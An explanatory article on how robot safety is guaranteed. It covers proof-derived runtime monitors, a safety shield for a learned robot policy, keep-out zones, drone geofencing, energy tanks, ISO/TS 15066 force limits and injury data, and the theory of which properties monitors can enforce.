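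The proof treats the tool tip as a point, so it doesn't cover the shaft. It holds only if the tool starts in a safe place and moves at a speed proportional to the surgeon's force, although the real robot uses a more complicated rule. The controller must also know how fast the force is changing, and this rate must stay constant until the next decision. Because the boundaries are flat, the permitted space can't have dents. A surgeon protecting an artery that juts into the operating area must therefore also give up some harmless space beside or behind it.

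### Monitors derived from a proof

A proof about a mathematical model implies safety for the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) puts it. ModelPlex, the method of Mitsch and Platzer, addresses this by deriving monitors from the model. Their software converts the model into inequalities that the device can evaluate while it runs, and proves that these inequalities imply agreement with the model. It produces three kinds of monitor:

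- The controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect. In the water tank, it tests whether the flow is within the proved limits. If not, a command that has a safety proof replaces it.
- The prediction monitor tests whether the command would still be safe if the real system departed from the model by up to a stated amount.
- The model monitor compares successive measurements. If the level was 60 litres and the net inflow was half a litre per second for 10 seconds, it should now be 65 litres. A reading of 68 would mean that the model no longer describes the tank, so the proof no longer applies and the device switches to a safe fallback.

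A model monitor could detect that an arm's worn brake slows the joint less than the device model predicts. By then the arm may already have moved too far, so the prediction monitor allows for such deviations in advance. According to Mitsch and Platzer, no guarantee is possible unless these deviations have a known limit.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the program that the device executes, and evaluates the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves like the model, and monitors check this while the device runs.

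### A safety layer for a learned policy

Like a drive's speed limit, these checks work even when the commands come from a neural network that nobody can verify. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) with Octo, a general-purpose network that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. In an air hockey task, the robot had to hit a puck into a goal while keeping its tool on the table surface, its arm clear of the table and its joints within their limits.

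ATACOM is a shield, a monitor that replaces a forbidden command with a permitted one. It sits between the network and the joint controller. Engineers write each limit as a function of the robot's state that must not become positive. ATACOM uses these functions and a model of the robot's motion to calculate which joint movements respect the limits, then converts every command into one of them.

The team trained Octo further on demonstrations of the task and tested it on a physical robot at several stages of training. The robot broke none of the limits with the layer but broke them heavily without it, and those violations grew as training went on, even though the demonstrations were safe. The robot also scored more often with the layer. This test covered one robot and one task, but it gives a reason not to rely on safe training data alone.

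ATACOM enforces only the limits that engineers have written down. Tölle and colleagues concede that formulating all the limits for a particular scene can be demanding, and none of the limits they list for air hockey concerns people.

### Zones fixed to the world or to a patient

If a table stands still relative to the robot's base, engineers can measure its position once and store it. If a zone is fixed to something that moves relative to the base, the device must convert the zone's coordinates into its own before checking a movement. With a 1° error in its estimated orientation, an arm on a mobile platform misplaces a point 0.8 m away by 14 mm, so it can enter the zone even if the swept-volume calculation is correct.

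Surgical robots have to match a scan of the patient with their own coordinates, a step called registration. In *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics*, Larby, Kershaw and colleagues (2025) built a robot that holds a drill on a planned axis while the surgeon controls its advance, and applied it to operations on dogs. They describe the calibration needed to make it precise enough. *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) replaces simple geometric boundaries with a three-dimensional model of the anatomy, and reports skull-cutting experiments. Such a boundary can follow curved bone closely, but only if registration places the model correctly.

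If the patient slides 5 mm along the table after registration without touching the arm, the same cut may reach an artery, even though the command, device model, joint readings and history are unchanged. The device can therefore prove locally that the tool stays out of a region in the robot's own coordinates, but not that it stays out of the artery. Avoiding that region protects the artery only if the registration still holds.

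A proof that a surgical tool stays within permitted space around a beating heart needs a premise about how the heart moves as well as where it is. *Towards Safe Robotic Surgical Systems* describes a controller for this kind of surgery, with a proof that the tool stays within a permitted distance and orientation of the heart. The method finds the control rule and the barrier function together. *Safety in Automated Surgery with the da Vinci Robot*, a student project, implemented barrier functions on a real surgical robot, and a beating heart was one of its use cases.

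### Drone zones that change with time and authority

A drone has no fixed base, so it needs both a position fix and a map to check that it stays within permitted space. Fortune (2015) describes a geofencing system from the manufacturer DJI. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and, by default, would not take off in them or enter them. Users with verified accounts could unlock some of the zones, so whether the system allowed a given flight could depend on the user.

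DJI introduced the system voluntarily in 2013. US rules require only that operators be warned, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its own US zone data with data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and turned its no-fly zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but leaves the decision to them. DJI (2025) justified the change on the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. The update applies only after pilots connect the app to the internet and confirm it, so two identical drones at the same spot could apply different rules.

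DJI had started a similar change in Europe a year earlier. Benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* reports that DJI's old zones did not match the official ones, and some pilots could not take off even when they were outside every restricted area. Since January 2026, DJI drones with an official EU class have used only the official national maps.

A proof that a drone's flight avoids the zones on a stored map shows that the flight stays within permitted space only if the map is current and comes from whoever has the authority to set the zones. A digital signature and an expiry date could help establish both conditions, but the drone would then need a reliable clock and a rule for what to do when the map expires.

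One restriction had no usable map. In January 2026 the FAA banned drone flights within 3,000 feet (914 m) horizontally and 1,000 feet (305 m) above the facilities and vehicles of several US government departments. The zones moved with the vehicles, some of which were unmarked or rented. The National Press Photographers' Association objected that journalists had no practical way to identify or avoid them, according to PetaPixel's *FAA Lifts Blanket Aerial Ban It Placed to Protect ICE Activity* (2026). A worst-case check would have had to treat every vehicle as a possible government vehicle, which would have grounded the drone almost anywhere near a road. By April 2026 the FAA had replaced the ban with advice to "avoid flying in proximity to" such vehicles. The advice gives no distance, so someone would have to choose one before a drone could check a flight against it.

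## What do force and energy limits guarantee about injury?

A keep-out zone protects whatever stays inside it. People who work beside a robot arm move around, so the arm can hit them without ever leaving its permitted space. Engineers therefore also limit how hard it can hit. A limit of this kind can support three different statements:

- The motors deliver at most 1 joule of energy.
- The force on a person stays below 140 newtons.
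- The arm injures nobody.

The controller can establish the energy limit from its own measurements. To derive a force limit from it, an engineer needs assumptions about the body part the arm hits. To conclude that the arm will not injure anyone, the engineer also needs assumptions about how much force the person hit can bear and about the tool's shape.

### An energy budget for the motors

An energy tank is a counter in the controller's software. It starts with a certain number of joules, and the controller pays for every movement out of it. A motor that applies a torque $\tau$ while its joint turns through a small angle $\Delta q$ does work $\tau\,\Delta q$. After each time step $n$, the software adds up this work over all the joints $i$ and subtracts it from the tank's energy $E$:

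$$E_{n+1}=E_n-\sum_i \tau_{i,n}\,\Delta q_{i,n}.$$

A torque of 10 N·m that turns a joint by 0.02 radians uses 0.2 J, so a tank with 1 J holds enough for five such steps. In *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023), the software disconnects the controller from the robot when the tank is empty. A more careful version disconnects it slightly earlier, because the software can measure the energy a step uses only afterwards, so the tank must always hold enough for the step that uses the most.

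The guarantee follows from the conservation of energy. Let $E_0$ be the tank's initial energy, $K_0$ the arm's kinetic energy at the start and $W_{\text{in}}$ the energy that the arm receives from outside. The energy $W_{\text{out}}$ that the arm passes on to its surroundings then satisfies

$$W_{\text{out}}\le E_0+K_0+W_{\text{in}}.$$

This holds whether the arm meets a hand, a wall or nothing. But $W_{\text{in}}$ has to include gravity. A 3 kg load that sinks by half a metre releases about 15 J, and if the motor brakes the load on its way down, the update rule adds this energy to the tank. An upper limit on the tank's contents keeps this energy from building up.

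Some designs also refill the tank with energy that the arm loses to damping. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) applies this to flying robots. In simplified form, its rule is

$$\dot E=\eta\,d-p,$$

where $d$ is the rate at which damping removes energy, $\eta$ the fraction returned to the tank (at most 1) and $p$ the power that the control action draws. The robot can then work for longer on the same initial budget. The bound still holds, because the returned energy had already left the robot's motion.

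A system is passive if it cannot give out more energy than it had at the start plus what it has received. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, explains that engineers want this property because a passive robot interacts stably with any passive environment, even one that nobody has modelled. According to *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026), engineers have used energy tanks in surgical robots and in mobile robots that interact with a changing environment.

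A passive arm can still be unsafe. An arm with 10,000 J in its tank is formally passive, but the tank will hardly ever restrict the controller. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (2022) adds that nothing stops the energy from leaving in a short burst. One joule released over 10 seconds is 0.1 W, but over 10 ms it is 100 W. Some designs therefore add "power valves", which limit how fast the controller can draw energy from the tank. Zanella and colleagues describe a recent version that guarantees a limit on power but cannot enforce an equally strict limit on energy at the same time.

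### From energy to force

The same energy produces different forces on different parts of the body. If tissue behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$ and absorbs an energy $E$, the force reaches $F=\sqrt{2kE}$. Half a joule produces 100 N on the abdomen, where the stiffness is 10 N/mm, and almost 390 N on the skull, where it is 150 N/mm.

These stiffness values come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work next to people. It describes four acceptable ways of doing this, and only one, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person. The specification sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. An older edition of the robot standard ISO 10218 applied the same limits to the whole body. According to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, that edition allowed a robot to work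 with people if it met any one of three limits: a tool speed of 0.25 m/s, a power of 80 W or a static force of 150 N.

Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for complete robot installations, adopts the force and pressure limits unchanged. ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a standard of its own, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the first part of the 2025 edition, which covers the robot alone, also specifies a test of the maximum force that smaller (Class I) robots can exert.

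To turn a force limit into a speed limit, ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact. The body part has a mass $m_H$ and a stiffness $k$. When the robot arrives at speed $v$, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is $m_Rv/(m_R+m_H)$. The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is

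$$\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad\text{with}\quad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

All of it goes into the spring, which holds $F^2/(2k)$ when it exerts a force $F$. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

$$v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

Take an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg. ISO/TS 15066 estimates this as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, so the arm might have 16 kg of moving parts and carry 2 kg. If it strikes a chest with a mass of 40 kg, $\mu$ is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg. With a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and a limit of 280 N, the arm may move at 280 / √(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s. For other body parts the same arm gets different limits:

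| Body part | Force limit for a brief impact | Mass | Stiffness | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.63 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.36 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.14 m/s |

The hand is stiffer than the chest but tolerates more than twice the speed, because it is light and moves out of the way. At 1.36 m/s, the robot arm carries 9.2 J of kinetic energy, but only about 0.5 J goes into deforming the hand. At 250 mm/s, the speed limit for programming a robot from close by, the model gives a force of 120 N on the face, almost twice what the table allows. According to a presentation by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute for factory automation, impacts to the head and neck are not allowed at all.

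An arm without information about its surroundings cannot determine which row of the table applies, so a worst-case check has to use the strictest. Zanella and colleagues calculated the speed limits this implies for a lightweight arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. To protect a face, the arm must stay below 0.15 m/s, or below 0.10 m/s if the head might have no room to move. It could move more than ten times as fast if it would only hit a limb or the torso and the person could recoil, but detecting this requires sensors that track people.

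The formula also uses the arm's speed relative to the person. If the arm moves towards a person's chest at 0.5 m/s while the person walks towards it at the same speed, their relative speed is 1 m/s and the force is 447 N.

The effective mass is part of the device model, but the usual estimate is rough because the true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the impact. If the true value is larger than the estimate, the calculated speed limit is too high. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) measured the impact forces of two commercial arms and found it useful to include distance from the robot's base and height in the workspace, along with speed, when predicting them. An engineer can make this correction without information about the surroundings. The estimate of the stiffness $k$ is also rough, and measuring the robot doesn't improve it. In a later study for the German accident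 insurers, Fraunhofer IFF replaced the single spring with a curve made of several straight segments.

The same model can set the size of an energy tank. The energy a body part may absorb is $F^2/(2k)$, about 0.5 J for the hand and 1.6 J for the chest. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses this value to limit the energy that a controller can put into the arm. The method can switch between budgets according to the body part closest to the robot, if the controller is told which one that is. Zanella and colleagues say the constraint is too strict in most cases, since it treats the body part as unable to move. For the hand, it would limit the 10 kg arm to 0.32 m/s instead of 1.36 m/s.

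### Brief impacts and clamping

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. A transient contact is a bump that lasts less than half a second, after which the body part can recoil. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part, such as a hand between the tool and a table, and keeps pressing. Because tissue tolerates more force for a short time, the limits for transient contact are twice as high, except for the skull, forehead and face. For the back of the hand, the limits are 280 N for transient contact and 140 N for quasi-static contact.

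A clamped hand also cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite, and the reduced mass $\mu$ rises from 0.57 kg to the arm's full 10 kg. The permitted speed falls to 140 / √(10 × 75,000) = 0.16 m/s, about an eighth of the limit for a free hand.

Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg in the formula, which would only halve the permitted speed, to 0.68 m/s. At that speed, their version of the model gives a force of 589 N on a hand that cannot move, more than four times the limit. They conclude that the official method may underestimate the risk when a body part is clamped, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

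Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied both situations with robots ranging from their own lightweight arm to a 2,350 kg industrial robot. In free impacts at 2 m/s, even the largest robot scored low on the head injury scale that car makers use in crash tests, because $\mu$ in the formula never exceeds the mass of the body part, however heavy the robot is. The team warned that this scale misses some injuries, and that heavy robots could break bones in the face at 0.5 to 1 m/s.

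When the head is clamped, the force on it depends heavily on the robot's mass. In simulations at 2 m/s, the lightweight arm pressed on the upper jaw with 1.2 kN and the largest robot with 23.6 kN, both above the roughly 0.66 kN that breaks the bone. At 1 m/s, the lightweight arm stayed just below that threshold, at 0.6 kN.

A slow arm can break the bone too. Suppose the elbow motor applies 10 N·m while the arm is almost straight. If the elbow lies 5 cm off the line between the shoulder and the tool, the arm can push along that line with 10 / 0.05 = 200 N. At 1 cm it can push with 1,000 N. As the arm straightens further, the possible force grows without limit, so capping motor torque does not cap the force. In the case Haddadin and colleagues analysed, the danger to a clamped upper jaw began 27 cm before the lightweight arm was fully stretched. If the arm stopped as soon as it sensed an external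 torque of 5% of its maximum, the dangerous range shrank to about 2 cm. A local check can forbid those last centimetres because the arm's geometry determines them.

### Whose pain the limits describe

The force limits mark the point where pain begins. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page of the German accident insurers' association, traces them to a recommendation by the association's institute IFA, which later went into ISO/TS 15066. Much of the data came from the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a measuring instrument against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person first felt pain.

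Nobody in that study was a child or ill, so the limits are weak evidence of what is safe in a kindergarten or a hospital ward. ISO's robot standard excludes such places. The Mainz team also tested only slowly applied pressure. The factor of two for brief impacts comes from other research. According to a Fraunhofer IFF presentation, some values in the table come from the literature and have not been tested on volunteers.

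Pain is a cautious limit because it normally starts before tissue is damaged. But this is again an assumption, and it concerns a single contact. Zanella and colleagues note that the standards offer no method for long or repeated contact, such as carrying a part together with a robot, which can strain muscles and joints without exceeding a force limit. The limits also don't cover what happens after the contact, for instance if a 200 N bump knocks somebody off a ladder.

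The permitted force also depends on contact area. DGUV (2019) describes it as a curve that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the area, with the permitted pressure as its slope. With a pressure limit of 200 N/cm², a corner that touches the skin over 0.1 cm² may press with at most 20 N. According to Fraunhofer IFF, the force values apply to blunt contacts and the pressure values to "semi-sharp" ones, so neither covers a blade.

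### The same force with a knife

In 2016, Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reported that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked a safety conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife is an acceptable application.

*Experimental Safety Study on Soft-tissue Injury in Robotics* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2011) tested what such a robot can do with a scalpel, a kitchen knife, a steak knife, scissors and a screwdriver. The tests, at the German Aerospace Center, used the lightweight arm, which weighs 14 kg and has torque sensors in every joint. The team took the tools out of their handles and glued them into rigid mountings, so that nothing would flex and soften the contact. A separate sensor in the wrist measured the force.

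In the first tests, the arm drove the kitchen knife towards a point 8 cm inside a block of silicone at 0.25 m/s, the speed that ISO 10218 recommended at the time for robots working with people. When the arm did not react to the contact, the knife went in 35 mm and the force reached 220 N. A blunt tool is allowed to hit a person's chest with more force than that. After further experiments with biological tissue, the researchers concluded that stab wounds can be fatal, depending on which organs lie beneath the skin, whereas free blunt impacts at up to 2 m/s carry a very limited risk.

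The earlier paper by Haddadin and colleagues cites medical literature in which a knife needs an average of 76.5 N to penetrate bare skin and 173.2 N to penetrate skin under three layers of clothing. The bare-skin value is about half the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for steady pressure on a hand. Sharper blades needed only 15 to 17 N in tests by Ní Annaidh and colleagues. A force of 76.5 N spread over a square centimetre is a firm push, but a knife can penetrate skin with the same force because a tip of a tenth of a square millimetre raises the pressure a thousandfold.

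An energy budget does not prevent such a cut either. If a blade presses skin in by 10 mm before cutting it, and the force rises steadily to 15 N, the blade does only 0.075 J of work, about one-seventh of the budget for a blunt impact on the hand.

The arm's own sensors can help, however, when a tool meets soft tissue, which gives way more slowly than bone. At 0.25 m/s, a knife takes 40 ms to push the skin in by 10 mm, and in that time an arm that senses the unexpected torque can stop or pull back. Haddadin and colleagues therefore found dangerous contacts with tools manageable "to a certain extent". They also found that control could do nothing about the peak force when a blunt tool hits bone, because it comes before any controller can respond. Reacting to unexpected torque is a local check, but an arm that pulls back at the first resistance cannot do tasks such as cutting bread.

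The device model can include the tool's shape, so that engineers can choose limits to match. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, collected data for this purpose because the limits in ISO 10218-2:2025 are based on blunt impacts. They mounted pigs' front feet on one pendulum, to represent a human hand and arm that can recoil, and struck them with a second pendulum that represented the robot. The second pendulum had an effective mass of 1.4 to 9.5 kg, moved at 1 to 2 m/s, and carried a wedge, a right-angled edge or a metal sheet 1.6 mm thick. The 1,080 slanted impacts caused 107 skin cuts, 80 at an angle of 70° and 27 at 45°, and 7 tendon injuries. Head-on impacts in earlier tests had done more damage.

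From these and earlier tests, the team derived a maximum kinetic energy for each shape and type of contact. They set each maximum at the 5th percentile, so about one in twenty of the impacts that caused a given injury had less energy than the maximum. None of the shapes was a sharpened blade. Pig skin is 1 to 6 mm thick, compared with about 2.3 mm on the back of a human hand.

If a controller has data showing that the arm is holding a metal sheet, it can look up the energy limit for that object and prove that the arm stays below it. The drop tests in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* supply similar limits for a hand that has no room to recoil. Both sets of limits apply only to hands and fingers, so a metal sheet that stays below them could still blind someone if it hit an eye.

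## Which properties can a runtime check enforce at all?

The limits on speed, position and energy apply to a single moment or movement. Other requirements concern the order of events. For example, a robot arm must not move while its guard door is open, and the brake must engage after every stop command. A monitor, which watches behaviour step by step and reports or blocks violations, can enforce only some of these requirements. Computer scientists developed much of the theory for security software, which can halt a program at any step. The theory needs some changes for physical devices, because a monitor can't halt a falling load or the passage of time.

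### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states or events that a system goes through, such as "guard closes, arm moves, guard opens". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever if a program ends. A property is a set of traces, and a device has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

A safety property rules something out. If a trace violates it, the violation is final after finitely many steps, whatever happens next. With $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ steps of a trace $\sigma$, a property $P$ is a safety property if

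$$\sigma\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\beta\notin P,$$

where $\beta$ stands for any infinite continuation. "The tool never moves faster than 250 mm/s" is a safety property, because once the tool has reached 260 mm/s, no amount of slow movement afterwards can undo the violation. The definition doesn't mention harm, so "the arm never paints a car door green" is a safety property too.

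A liveness property requires something to happen. Any finite behaviour $\alpha$ can still go on to satisfy it:

$$\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in P.$$

"The brake eventually engages" is a liveness property. Even if the brake hasn't engaged for an hour, it may still engage in the next second.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose a gripper must not release a load before the load rests on a table, which is a safety property, and the load must eventually reach the table, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

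The proof constructs both parts. Let $S$ contain every trace whose finite beginnings can all be continued into a trace in $P$. $S$ is a safety property because any trace outside it has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$. Let $L$ contain every trace except those that are in $S$ but not in $P$. A trace is then in both $S$ and $L$ exactly when it is in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation is in $P$, it is also in $L$. If none is, then no continuation is in $S$, so all of them are in $L$. For the gripper, $S$ forbids dropping the load, and $L$ excludes only the case in which the gripper holds the load in the air forever.

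To prove a safety property, engineers show that every step keeps the device within a set of acceptable states, as with the invariant sets for keep-out zones. To prove a liveness property, they look for a quantity that keeps falling until the required event has to happen. If an arm is 300 mm from its home position and each step brings it at least 1 mm closer, it arrives within 300 steps.

Liveness alone is often too weak a requirement for a machine. A ventilator that waits an hour before the next breath still satisfies "the next breath eventually comes". Adding a deadline fixes this and also turns the requirement into a safety property. If a brake must engage within 200 ms of a stop command, the violation is final once more than 200 ms have passed without the brake engaging. Somebody has to choose the deadline, and the new requirement is stricter than the original, since a brake that engages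 after 250 ms now counts as a failure.

### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, concluded that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by observing a program's steps and halting the program when the next step would break a rule.

A runtime monitor observes a single run, so it can only enforce a rule that each run satisfies or violates by itself. This excludes rules that compare runs. For example, whether a delivery drone's route reveals who ordered a medicine depends on the routes it would have flown for other customers. The monitor also can't let a run break the rule on the chance that later steps will correct the violation, because the run might end there. So if it has to reject the beginning of a run, it has to reject every continuation as well. Finally, if the monitor halts a run, it does so after finitely many steps, so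 every violation must occur within finitely many steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider excludes theorem provers from this limit on monitors because they can examine a program's text and draw conclusions about all its possible runs. A proof certificate that comes with a program can therefore establish that the program will eventually command the brake to close, although no halting monitor could enforce this.

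Schneider describes his monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted transitions between them. If the next event has no transition from the current state, the monitor halts the program. For the rule "no motion while the guard is open", two states are enough:

| Current state | Next event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Guard closed | motion command | permits it |
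| Guard closed | guard opens | changes to "guard open" |
| Guard open | guard closes | changes to "guard closed" |
| Guard open | motion command | has no transition, so it halts the arm |

Given the sequence "move, open, close, move, open, move", this automaton permits the first two motion commands and blocks the third. It needs one bit of memory to store whether the guard is open. Some safety properties need unlimited memory, but Schneider found none among the security rules that real systems use. A monitor that limits an infusion pump's hourly dose only has to store what the pump delivered in the past hour.

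Halting monitors are easy to combine. If one monitor enforces the guard rule and another a speed limit, both rules hold when the monitors run together, because either can halt the arm. Monitors that correct commands are not always so easy to combine. In the surgical robot that Kouskoulas and colleagues analysed, the correction for one boundary could push the tool through another.

A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that permits everything the strict one does, which is why worst-case checks work. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, the strict rule can forbid everything.

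The guard automaton works only if every motion command reaches it. Commands might come from the main program, a hand-held controller or a maintenance mode, and the arm might sag without any command if somebody releases a brake by hand. Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages, which has to cover every way a program might send one. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) treats linking a system's low-level actions to the events named in a rule as a separate task that developers must do. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor, because if it could overwrite the stored bit, it could move the arm with the guard open.

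A halted device complies with any rule that only forbids actions. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a shop, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. The shop can keep the money and shut down without breaking the rule. Likewise, if a pump may do nothing after an order except deliver the dose, it can comply by stopping forever, even if the patient needs the drug.

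### Monitors that hold back and insert commands

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that monitors can enforce more than safety properties if they can do more than halt the program. The paper's edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts or insert one that it didn't request. The automaton must be sound, meaning that it outputs only acceptable sequences of actions, and transparent, meaning that it leaves acceptable sequences unchanged.

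The rule that a drone must land after every take-off isn't a safety property, because a sequence of commands without a landing can still get one later. A halting monitor can't enforce this rule, because the program may never send a landing command after the monitor permits a take-off, and the drone never flies if the monitor forbids it. An edit automaton can hold back "take off", "fly 200 m north" and "fly back" until "land" arrives, then release all four commands together, so the drone stays on the ground if "land" never comes.

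Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for what they call infinite renewal properties. An infinite sequence satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. If the drone keeps completing flights, the sequence so far satisfies the rule again after each landing. If one flight never ends, only the beginnings up to the previous landing satisfy it. The proof also requires that a program can decide whether each finite sequence is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable. Every safety property belongs to this class, and so do some liveness properties and some properties that are neither safety nor liveness.

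The method fails when sequences overlap without end. Suppose two drones take turns watching a forest, and each takes off before the other lands. One drone is always in the air, so a monitor that waits until every take-off has a matching landing never releases anything after the first take-off. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same problem for a program that opens and closes two resources. A separate monitor for each drone could let the flights go ahead, but the monitors might reorder the commands and leave the forest unwatched for a while.

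Holding commands back also works only if the program can continue as if the device had carried them out. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails when an action needs an outside system. For example, no reply will come to an email that the monitor has held back. Most robot programs have this problem because they choose each command from what the sensors measure after the previous one. If a drone needs a camera picture from the air to find its landing spot, its program can't issue the landing command while the monitor keeps the drone on the ground. A delay can also make a command miss its target. If a box is on a conveyor belt moving at 0.2 m/s and the monitor delays the pick-up command by 1.5 s, the box is 30 cm further along when the gripper closes.

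The landing rule also concerns commands rather than flight. A command sequence can end in "land" even though the battery runs out halfway.

Inserting a command is often more practical than holding one back, because the monitor can act without waiting for the rest of a sequence. Shields such as ATACOM insert commands, as does a drive that brakes an arm after a speed violation.

### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

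A runtime monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider noticed that it can't enforce a rule that no user may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock and the violation occurs anyway. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps.

The same change of wording would be risky on a machine. A monitor can enforce "the controller sends no more than ten further motion commands before the brake engages" by blocking the eleventh command, but the arm could keep coasting after the tenth until friction stops it.

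Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this part of the theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and events that it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a failure. They compare two rules with a time limit:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units, unless the system stops.

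The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the login rule. Only a login can violate that rule, and the monitor can refuse the login. One clock tick too many violates the delivery rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a clock tick.

For the arm, the login rule corresponds to "no motion for three seconds after a fault signal", which a monitor can enforce by refusing motion commands. The delivery rule corresponds to "the brake engages within 200 ms of a stop command". Suppose the clock ticks every 50 ms. Four ticks after a stop command, the brake can still engage in time. If it hasn't engaged by the fifth tick, the violation is final. A monitor that can only block commands can't prevent this, because no command caused the violation.

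Basin and colleagues give three conditions that are necessary and sufficient for a monitor that can only block events to enforce a property. Every violation must become irreversible at an event the monitor could have prevented, a program must be able to decide whether a finite trace is still acceptable, and doing nothing must be acceptable at the start.

The guard automaton fails the condition if its rule is meant to forbid motion itself, not just motion commands. The monitor can refuse the next command, but it can't stop somebody from opening the door while the arm is moving. At 0.5 m/s, the arm from the stopping-distance example would move for another 0.35 s with the guard open. Engineers can reword the rule to forbid only new motion commands. They can also fit a lock that keeps the door shut until the arm stops, so that opening the door becomes an event the system can prevent.

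A monitor that can apply the brake itself is in a better position. Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, distinguish events that a monitor can cause, events that it can suppress and events that it can only observe. Their monitor can also act just before a clock tick, without waiting for the program to do something. It can therefore meet a deadline by causing the required event at the last moment. To do so, it has to be fast enough. The time $t$ between ticks must satisfy

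$$t>\delta_S+2\,\delta_C+\delta_M,$$

where $\delta_S$ is the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out the monitor's instructions, $\delta_C$ the longest time for a message between system and monitor, and $\delta_M$ the longest time the monitor needs to decide. If these are 10, 5 and 20 ms, they add up to 40 ms and a tick of 50 ms is long enough. If the monitor needs 35 ms, the total is 55 ms and it can miss the deadline.

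Hublet and colleagues assume that the system carries out the events that the monitor causes. A software system can usually delete a file when told to, but a brake can stick, so the monitor can cause only the brake command, not the brake's engagement. If the brake must engage within 200 ms of a stop command and takes up to 100 ms to engage, the monitor must issue the brake command within 100 ms of the stop command. The monitor can enforce that deadline, but concluding that the brake engages within 200 ms also requires assuming that the brake works.

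### Properties that never get a verdict

A monitor that can't prevent a violation may still be useful if it can report one. In Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, a monitor's verdict is true if every continuation of the execution so far satisfies the property, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. For "the brake eventually engages", the verdict is inconclusive until the brake engages and true from then on, so it is never false.

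Under a common definition, a property is monitorable if every finite behaviour has some continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that every safety property is monitorable in this sense. If all continuations of a finite behaviour satisfy the property, the verdict is already true. Otherwise, some continuation violates it, and because a violation of a safety property is final after finitely many steps, that continuation leads to a verdict of false.

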